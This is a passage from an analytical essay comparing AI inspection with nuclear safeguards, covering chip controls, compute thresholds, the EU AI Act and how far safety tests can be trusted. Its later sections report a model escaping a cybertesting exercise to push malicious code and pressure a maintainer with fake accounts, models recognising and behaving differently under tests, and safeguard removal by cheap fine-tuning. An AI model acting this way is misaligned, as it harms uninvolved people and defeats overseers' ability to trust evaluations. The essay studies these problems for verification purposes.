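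Models can also do harm without any failure on the developer's part. Trager and colleagues point out that people anywhere can use a model over the internet, that thieves may copy one, and that someone could release a pathogen far from where an AI system helped to design it. In *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*, Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, says that a major software vulnerability can cost more than €1 million on the grey market, while advanced AI can produce attacks in minutes or hours for a fraction of what human experts cost. Distance doesn't protect against a cyberattack as it does against a reactor accident, which does most of its damage nearby.

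Researchers in China make the same argument. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), led by a Chinese and a Cambridge researcher, stresses that AI's risks cross borders. Its figures are weak evidence, though. Of the 11,079 cyberattacks it counts in the year to June 2024, 322 (about 3 percent) hit more than one EU country, and the count covers all cyberattacks, whether or not the attackers used AI. The incidents of 2026 are better evidence.

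Developers have some interest in preventing harm. A company whose model is stolen loses its most valuable asset, so it has a reason to guard the model, much as a state has a reason to guard its plutonium. But it has no reason to spend more on security than the model is worth to it, even if thieves could do far more damage to others. Belfield cites a five-level security scale from RAND, an American research institute, and reports that in 2024 no company had reached the third level, which would probably stop criminal gangs. Competition also pushes companies and governments to take more risk.

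The owner's self-interest is therefore weaker protection for AI than for reactors. This is a good argument for international rules, but it does not make governments likely to accept them. Governments accepted safeguards inspectors because they distrusted one another over the bomb, but they did not accept safety inspectors even after Chernobyl.

Governments also distrust one another over AI, but they have not agreed on which systems nobody may build. They probably worry most about military use, which most AI rules exclude. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds repeated exemptions for defence and national security, most clearly in the EU's AI Act. Inspectors enforcing today's AI rules would therefore be unable to examine military work.

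Trager and colleagues sensibly propose dealing with civilian AI first. They expect the serious risks to appear there because private companies build most frontier models, and they think military agreements will take longer. Their plan would still have to work without the fear that made governments accept inspection in 1968.

The disagreement about whether that fear could develop is partly about evidence. In 2024 Klein and Patrick called the existential danger from AI theoretical "for now", and saw nothing like the threat of mutual destruction that had pushed Washington and Moscow towards arms control. Belfield replies that the main governments already agree that frontier AI could threaten national security, and that testing will show how serious the danger is. Later events support him on smaller dangers. According to the European Commission, the EU's scientific advisers held a special meeting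 in October 2026 on incidents in which developers had lost control of models. None of these incidents came close to the catastrophe that would make rivals feel equally exposed.

In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union could at least agree on keeping nuclear weapons from other countries. The United States and China may likewise find it easier to agree on keeping dangerous models from terrorists and smaller states than on limiting themselves.

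### Could chips or models buy inspection?

Sellers of reactors and fuel could insist on inspection because buyers had few other suppliers. Suppliers of AI chips seem to have even more leverage. Belfield notes that each item on the nuclear exporters' list of dual-use goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. These companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Chips also go out of date within a few years, so a seller keeps its leverage after delivery, whereas the IAEA could not keep its leverage once it had supplied a research reactor.

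Cloud computing gives the supplier still more control, because customers only rent the chips, which stay in someone else's data centre, and the supplier can stop the service at any time. Most countries would be customers. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, reports that only 30 countries have public cloud centres with the right kind of chips, and that the United States and China have nearly half of them.

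So far, though, the United States has mostly used its control of chips to deny them to rivals. It began restricting sales to China in October 2022 without offering to lift the restrictions in return for inspection. It came closest to such a bargain in January 2025, with a rule that would have let companies in most countries buy more chips if they met security requirements. The next administration dropped the rule that May, before companies had to comply. Belfield presents his proposed agreement as an improvement for China because it would offer a way to regain access.

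Denying access to chips has had mixed results. According to Gomes, American prosecutors broke up one network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At about $30,000 each, that is roughly 5,000 chips, too few for a leading developer, but this was only one network. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled leading American systems, despite the restrictions. The World Internet Conference report calls export controls a zero-sum approach that may weaken the countries imposing them.

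Access to models is much weaker leverage. DeepSeek's model was "open-weight", meaning that anyone could download its weights, the numbers that make it work, and run it on their own computers. The supplier cannot take such a model back. Gomes cites experiments in which further training on ten examples, costing less than 20 cents, was enough to undo a model's safeguards. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that open models may lag the best models by only several months. A government that wanted AI for schools and hospitals could refuse inspection and use an open model. The lag might matter more to a government trying to defend its networks against the newest models.

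Governments also have little precedent for jointly controlling software exports. The closest precedent that *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* finds is a 2013 decision by the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 exporting countries, to add software for breaking into computers to its control list.

Gomes argues more generally that if rich countries restrict access and offer nothing in its place, users turn to smuggled chips, informal tools and foreign providers that nobody supervises. He would let models circulate widely, build checks into the chips that run them, and create an international body with a role like the IAEA's. His plan depends on the technical question of whether such checks can work, but he is right that pressure on buyers fails if they can get AI elsewhere.

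Klein and Patrick argue that countries accepted the NPT's conditions because there was "no alternative provider", whereas a government that disliked Western conditions on AI could turn to China, which attaches few to its technology. But nuclear buyers sometimes did have an alternative, as France could buy uranium without safeguards in the 1960s. Conditions became reliable only after the main suppliers, including the Soviet Union, adopted the same rule. An AI bargain would need China to require the same inspections as Western suppliers do.

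China controls some AI exports too. In 2020 it added technologies such as speech recognition and personalised recommendation to its list of exports that need a government licence, which gave it a say in any sale of TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. But Chinese companies offer their models online and release many of them as open weights, so a country that refused Western inspection could still use Chinese AI.

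### The countries with most of the AI

The NPT could exempt five countries because it was meant to stop others from getting nuclear weapons. An AI agreement with a similar aim, such as keeping dangerous models from new countries or armed groups, could also exempt the leading countries. But an agreement to prevent accidents at the leading developers could not exempt those countries. Gomes cites estimates that the United States has about three quarters of the world's AI supercomputing power and China about 15 percent. Their combined share is much larger than the share of the world's nuclear plants that the four weapon states with the most reactors had in 1987.

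These two countries are also the hardest to bargain with. The United States can buy American chips without anyone's permission. China needs foreign chips, but it has its own developers and a growing chip industry, and it regards the American controls as hostile.

Belfield would therefore probably start without China. He cites hostility between the two governments, China's objections to the chip controls, and Western fears of Chinese espionage. Allies could also use their joint control of chips to encourage other countries to join. He accepts the drawback that countries inside the agency would follow rules that a major competitor ignored. He proposes to keep talking to China at wider summits until an agreement becomes possible.

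An agency of American allies would resemble Euratom more than the IAEA. Beijing could object to allied inspectors at American companies, as Moscow once objected to Euratom's inspectors in West Germany. Hatz (2025) reports a similar warning from Boudreaux and colleagues in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works. They attribute the failure of the 1946 American plan to Soviet suspicion that it would lock in American superiority, and think rivals will not see any AI proposal that would do the same as fair.

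Belfield also expects complaints about hierarchy from countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which buy many chips but had no effective regulation of frontier AI when he wrote. He replies that American chip controls already affect the whole world and will continue, so critics should compare his plan with those controls, not with free trade. This is a fair answer to a country that wants chips, but it would do less to persuade China, which would be joining rules its rivals had written.

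The Chemical Weapons Convention may be a better model than the NPT for the countries leading in AI, because it does not exempt them from inspection. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) counts both treaties among the strongest precedents for binding AI rules with inspection. But the chemical treaty followed a decision to ban a class of weapons for everyone. The United States and China have not yet found anything in AI that both are willing to give up, and China has instead proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization.

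The concentration of AI development in a few companies would help if the two governments did agree. Belfield estimates that international rules could focus on the five to ten largest companies, whereas a reactor inspectorate would have had hundreds of plants to visit.

### Private developers and missing regulators

Sceptics of the nuclear comparison often point out that private companies build most AI. Klein and Patrick say that an IAEA for AI would have to spell out those companies' legal duties. This is a problem of drafting more than of principle, since safeguards already apply to many private nuclear companies, as *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) notes. The state makes the commitment and uses its own law to make the companies comply.

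That arrangement needs a state that supervises its companies, and few states have a regulator for frontier AI. China has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023, but Klein and Patrick see their main purpose as controlling information. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models but does not license them. Rost's *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* concluded that companies' voluntary commitments were what actually governed the most capable systems, though it was published in April 2026, before the EU's enforcement powers took effect.

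The lack of national AI regulators could make international rules easier to adopt but harder to verify. By the time of Chernobyl, national reactor regulators were established enough to resist foreign supervision. AI today is more like nuclear power in the 1950s, so international rules might meet less resistance now than in ten years. But international inspectors would have few records to check. INFCIRC/153 relies on the state to keep accounts of its nuclear material that the IAEA can audit, and most governments keep nothing similar for AI.

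Trager and colleagues propose that an international organisation check national regulators. They argue that governments with leading developers would fear losing industrial secrets to international inspectors, as West Germany and Japan did in the 1960s, and that a domestic regulator could respond faster when a company broke the rules. Countries without the staff to monitor companies could ask the international organisation to do it for them.

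A certificate for a regulator would not show that the companies it supervises are safe. Four rounds of peer review before Fukushima did not persuade Japan to make its regulator independent. The threat of losing trade would put much more pressure on a government than those reviews did, but only if other countries were willing to carry it out. They seem unlikely to ban American goods because the United States had failed its review. Customs officers would also struggle to tell which goods had been made with AI from an uncertified country. Trager and colleagues suggest starting with a smaller group of countries and expanding it, which would make agreement easier but probably leave out one of the two countries leading in AI.

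### Europe's power over its own market

The European Union has gone furthest towards binding safety rules for frontier AI, and it did so without a treaty with the countries where most developers are based. Its AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office since 2 August 2026.

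The Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. It can tell the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's sale, or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing access to the model. Another regulation, in force since 10 August, sets out how companies must give access and how they can defend themselves before being fined, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

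The AI Act sets the same kind of general standard as the Convention on Nuclear Safety, but adds a penalty and a right of inspection, which gives access to the model rather than to the company's buildings. No outside authority has comparable powers over reactor safety, even within the EU.

The EU can impose binding rules on foreign AI developers because they sell their models across borders, which makes the models more like radioactive cargo than like a reactor. A developer that wants European customers has to accept European rules. The AI Act did not need American consent, so the United States could not block it as it blocked the Swiss amendment in 2015, but it could still put pressure on the EU through trade.

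The AI Act also supports the explanation that governments accept inspection more readily when it falls on others. EU members refused to give the Commission inspectors for their reactors, but they gave it strong powers over AI companies, and most of the largest AI companies are American or Chinese. Klein and Patrick report that the members with misgivings about the rules for general-purpose models were France, Germany and Italy, which had hopes for their own AI industries.

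Market access has clear limits as a source of power. A company can keep its best model out of Europe, and military systems are exempt. The Commission cannot recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. The Act's strictest duties fall mainly on models trained using more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and Gomes warns that smaller models may escape them even after someone has stripped out their safeguards. The AI Office is also small. Before the powers took effect, Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* put the number working on AI safety at 40.

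The largest gap concerns work inside the laboratory. The AI Act exempts research, and the hacks of 2026 happened during testing. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that the AI Office judged the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient, then asked the companies how they contain, test and monitor their models. Some lawyers argue that the exemption puts such testing beyond the Act's reach. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

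If the lawyers are right, Europe can regulate a model it buys but not the experiments that produce it, which would put an AI laboratory in much the same position as a foreign reactor. The Commission said in December that it was still assessing the two companies' replies. It could open formal proceedings that month or in January.

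## Which of the technical reasons apply to AI?

Even if governments agreed to AI inspections, the inspectors would need something to measure, as safeguards inspectors measure plutonium and uranium. Most proposals for AI inspection treat computing power as the nearest equivalent.

### Counting chips

Training data and algorithms are information, so a developer can copy or move them without leaving a trace, but advanced chips are physical objects that few companies can make. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of them. They cite the research group Epoch AI, which has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them.

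Developers also need a great many chips to train a leading model. Suppose a training run takes 10^26 arithmetic operations, ten times the level at which the EU's strictest duties begin. Suppose also that each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, about 40 percent of the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, a chip announced in 2022. The run then takes:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds

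Ninety days contain about 7.8 million seconds, so the developer needs:

2.5 × 10^11 ÷ (7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 32,000 chips

These chips and their cooling would draw about 32 megawatts, roughly as much as 25,000 American homes. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s, because these have large and unusual cooling plants. At 1,000 chips the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. One program for spotting data centres in satellite pictures found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller sites.

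A patient developer could do the same training run with 10,000 chips in about 290 days, much as a state could take a little plutonium each month. A government could also hide a site. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could rule out a concealed site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, which is enough for this run.

Existing chips are the hardest to count. Inspectors could follow new chips from the few factories that make them, but Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that around a million chips have no known owner. Most of these probably belong to smaller companies, but a million chips as fast as those in the example could do about 30 such runs at once. Inspectors could tell from the americium in North Korea's plutonium that the country's declaration was false, but an ordinary chip keeps no comparable record of its past work.

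### Where the likeness to plutonium fails

The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb depends on physics, and the Agency has used the same figure of 8 kilograms since the 1970s. The computing power needed for a given AI ability, however, falls as developers find better methods. If it halved every year, a model that takes 32,000 chips to train today would take 4,000 in three years, too few for satellites to find reliably. Draft agreements propose limits from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. At the chip speed assumed above, reaching those limits in 90 days would take between 320 and 320,000 chips, so inspectors could probably enforce the highest limit but would struggle to find someone breaking the lowest.

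Experts disagree about whether compute thresholds should rise or fall. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold to 10^26 operations, because the computing power behind leading models has doubled about every six months. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* predicts that better methods will make any fixed limit too high. Both can be right, because a threshold meant to single out the largest developers has to rise with their spending, while one meant to prevent a particular dangerous ability has to fall as methods improve.

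*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests lowering the limit whenever a model reaches a given test score with less computing power than earlier models needed. That is sensible, but the limit would then depend on tests, which are much harder to agree on than the number of chips in a building.

Stealing a model also leaves nothing missing from an inventory, because a thief who copies the weights leaves the original in place. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, take up one terabyte and fit on a pocket-sized drive.

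| | Plutonium | AI chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Amount that matters** | About 8 kg | Falls as methods improve | One copy |
| **Theft leaves a shortage** | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Outsiders can find it** | By radiation and stray particles | By satellite, at large sites | Hardly at all |

Developers can also make a model more capable after the training run that inspectors counted. Ansari lists several ways to do this while staying below a threshold: training the model further on a narrow subject, enlarging it, teaching it from a stronger model's answers, or letting it compute for longer on each question. Similarly, a state can enrich uranium reactor fuel further. But that takes an enrichment plant, which inspectors can look for, while further training may need only a few chips.

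### What inspectors could check today

Ansari rated 20 ways of using hardware to govern AI by how close each is to working. Inspectors could already visit data centres, read electricity meters and, with a cloud company's help, examine its billing records. Software that monitors power and network use has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten kinds of model. The companies in those trials co-operated, and nobody has systematically tested the software against a developer trying to disguise training.

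Methods for checking a chip's location are nearly ready. A server sends the chip a coded question and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves the chip is near the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

Counting a chip's operations is harder, although the H100 already has counters that do this. Nvidia built them to find faults, and someone who controls the chip's software may be able to tamper with them. Ansari reports estimates that chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop secure versions, and another four years to get them into wide use. By then more countries may be able to make advanced chips, in which case regulating today's few manufacturers would no longer be a convenient way to impose the rule.

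Ansari argues that such devices need only reveal tampering, as the IAEA's seals do. That seems the right standard, because a government with physical possession of a chip could probably defeat any lock on it, and safeguards have never depended on unbreakable seals.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record the data entering and leaving a group of chips without a processor that both sides have to trust. This could help rivals such as the United States and China, which would suspect each other's equipment. The method does not detect chips that a country has not declared.

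Until better devices exist, people would have to do much of the checking. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, combines on-site inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and checks built into chips. If these could not show what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch the chips off. The commentary mentions the American nuclear regulator, which keeps two resident inspectors at each power plant, as a precedent for constant monitoring. This shows that companies can tolerate permanent inspectors, but these inspectors are Americans enforcing their own country's law.

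All these methods measure how much computing a developer does or, at best, what kind. A developer could comply with every limit on computing and still release a dangerous model. To judge a model's safety, inspectors must examine how it behaves, which is closer to judging how well people run a reactor.

### How far can outsiders trust a test?

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, with an open internet connection. The model left the exercise and submitted malicious code to a real software project, then created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs.

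Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident for the Institute in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They took the model's summary of its work just before it submitted the code, and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They either let the model continue, with software simulating the outside world, or asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise. Once they had added about four pieces, the model usually answered, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But when they let it continue, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 pieces of evidence. When they added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples.

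In the replays, six of the seven models often attacked in situations where, if asked, they answered that attacking would cause harm. A model's answers about its own conduct are therefore poor evidence for an outsider, much like the national reports that governments write about their own reactors, so inspectors would have to watch what a model does.

Even that may mislead them if the model behaves better when it recognises a test. Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model, did not attack in the replays, but Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because its reasoning more often mentioned that someone might be testing it. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the Institute and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models improved because of better training or because they recognised the test. An inspector would need to know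 which explanation is right to decide whether to approve Opus 5.5.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They showed 12 models 746 records, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which was which. The score was the chance that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random record of real use, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each commercial family did best. Some of their success may reflect the style of the records, since the identity of the model that produced a record explained about 11 percent of the variation in scores. The study measured whether models can recognise a test when asked, which does not show that they act differently when they recognise one.

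The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently during tests they can identify. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a leading model because the model's frequent mentions of being tested made the results unreliable. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites experiments in which models whose output mentioned being tested behaved much as they did otherwise. The evaluator was still right to decline, because an inspector who cannot tell whether good behaviour is genuine should not vouch for it.

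Reactor inspectors face a milder form of this problem, since a plant's staff can tidy up before an announced visit. But inspectors can also arrive unannounced, and a cracked pipe stays cracked during an inspection. Rost argues that forcing a company to disclose its secrets would make a simple system open to inspection, but that even full access to a model's weights and training records does not solve the problem of a model that adjusts to its tests.

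### Trade secrets

Inspectors would still need much of that access. Järviniemi and colleagues ran the models without the filters that normally block help with hacking, and could read their full reasoning, which developers often show the public only in summary. For the incident, the Institute and Anthropic agreed that a few researchers on each side could read the complete records, while a larger group saw versions with sensitive details removed. The Institute also gave METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, access for an independent review.

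An earlier arrangement between METR and Anthropic worked less well for outsiders. Anthropic let METR see extensive internal data to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, but kept the right to remove confidential material from the published result. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say how much they depended on the removed material.

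A British House of Commons committee then asked about the redactions. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused to give the committee the full report because the information could help competitors, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The IAEA can pass what its inspectors learn to its Board, but METR has no comparable body to report to.

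Access did not settle every question, even for METR. Anthropic had concluded that its July models were below an early-warning threshold for the risks of automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low but finds it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold. Two groups of experts with much the same evidence could disagree about whether a company had passed its own limit, whereas experts seldom disagree about a count of fuel assemblies.

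Some methods would let inspectors check a claim without learning the secret behind it. In one that Ansari describes, which is still at the research stage, a developer saves copies of the model at intervals during training and records the data used. Inspectors repeat a few stretches of the training on a computer that both sides trust, to see whether the claimed training produces the claimed model. This could show how a developer trained a model and how much computing that took, but inspectors would still have to test the model for safety.

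Secrets are also harder to protect when inspectors need to understand a complicated system. Hatz summarises a study of American nuclear safety co-operation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, which found that sharing more complex technology required much more trust because each side risked exposing sensitive information. AI inspectors would face the same problem at companies whose main assets are methods a rival could copy after reading a few pages.

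### Tests that wear out

AI tests become outdated far faster than reactor codes. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In March 2026, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the best model's horizon was estimated at about 12 hours but could be anywhere from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR's tasks had become too easy to separate the strongest models.

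METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If that pace held, horizons would grow about a thousandfold in the three years between review meetings of the Convention on Nuclear Safety. Even in the two-year cycle of the sea cargo code, they would grow roughly a hundredfold. A limit that negotiators wrote into such a code could be useless before the next meeting.

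Writing new tests also takes skilled people. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked AI models to design evaluations, and that its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

METR's time horizon estimates are more reliable as a trend than as a level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, but a consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. A model rated at 20 hours might really be at 9 or 46. A company could therefore easily dispute a legal limit of 24 hours, while a rule that required closer inspection when progress sped up would rest on firmer evidence.

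The fear of freezing standards in place, which kept detailed codes out of the Convention on Nuclear Safety, is therefore an even stronger argument against naming particular tests in an AI treaty. But a treaty could oblige developers to admit inspectors and let the inspectors choose the tests, so the tests could change without amending the treaty. The EU has taken a step in this direction by letting the Commission revise the AI Act's thresholds without a new law. Under such a treaty, governments would have to give inspectors more discretion than they have been willing to give the IAEA over power reactors.

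### Could AI become easier to check than a reactor?

There is a serious case that outsiders could check the safety of an AI model more easily than that of a reactor. Nobody can cause a hundred accidents at a power station to see how the staff respond, but Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises without putting anyone at risk. Several countries could also test exact copies of the same model at once while it stays in service. Identical copies share the same faults, whereas two reactors of the same design can differ in their staff and upkeep.

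Testers can put an upper limit on an AI model's failure rate much faster than on a reactor's. If a system passes *n* independent trials without a failure, a tester can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. Showing from experience alone that reactors have serious accidents less than once in 10,000 years of operation would therefore take 30,000 reactor-years without one, or about 68 years with 440 reactors. For a model, 3,000 trials without a failure would put the rate below 0.1 percent, and testers could run them in parallel.

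Developers can also search complete records of what their models did. After its models reached the internet during tests, Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million records that a first scan had flagged. The review found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others as serious. Finding the known cases is some evidence that the search works, though Anthropic was checking its own records with its own model.

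A tester can also examine and adjust a model's internal activity while it runs. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during the test as it did with real users. Inspectors would need the model's weights to do this, so developers would have to trust inspectors with their most valuable secret.

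All of this assumes that the trials resemble real use. If a model recognises 90 percent of 3,000 tests and behaves well in those for that reason, only 300 tests provide evidence about its ordinary conduct, and the upper limit on its failure rate rises from 0.1 percent to 1 percent. If it recognises all 3,000, the tests provide no such evidence. Criminals would also search for the rare requests that make a model misbehave, so a low average failure rate offers little protection against them. A test result applies only to the model with the tools and instructions it had at the time.

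Testers have sometimes made their trials realistic enough to pass for real use. In April, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) described a set-up from the AI Security Institute that none of the models tested could reliably tell from real use. But by the autumn, Järviniemi and colleagues had to leave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of their replays because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results.
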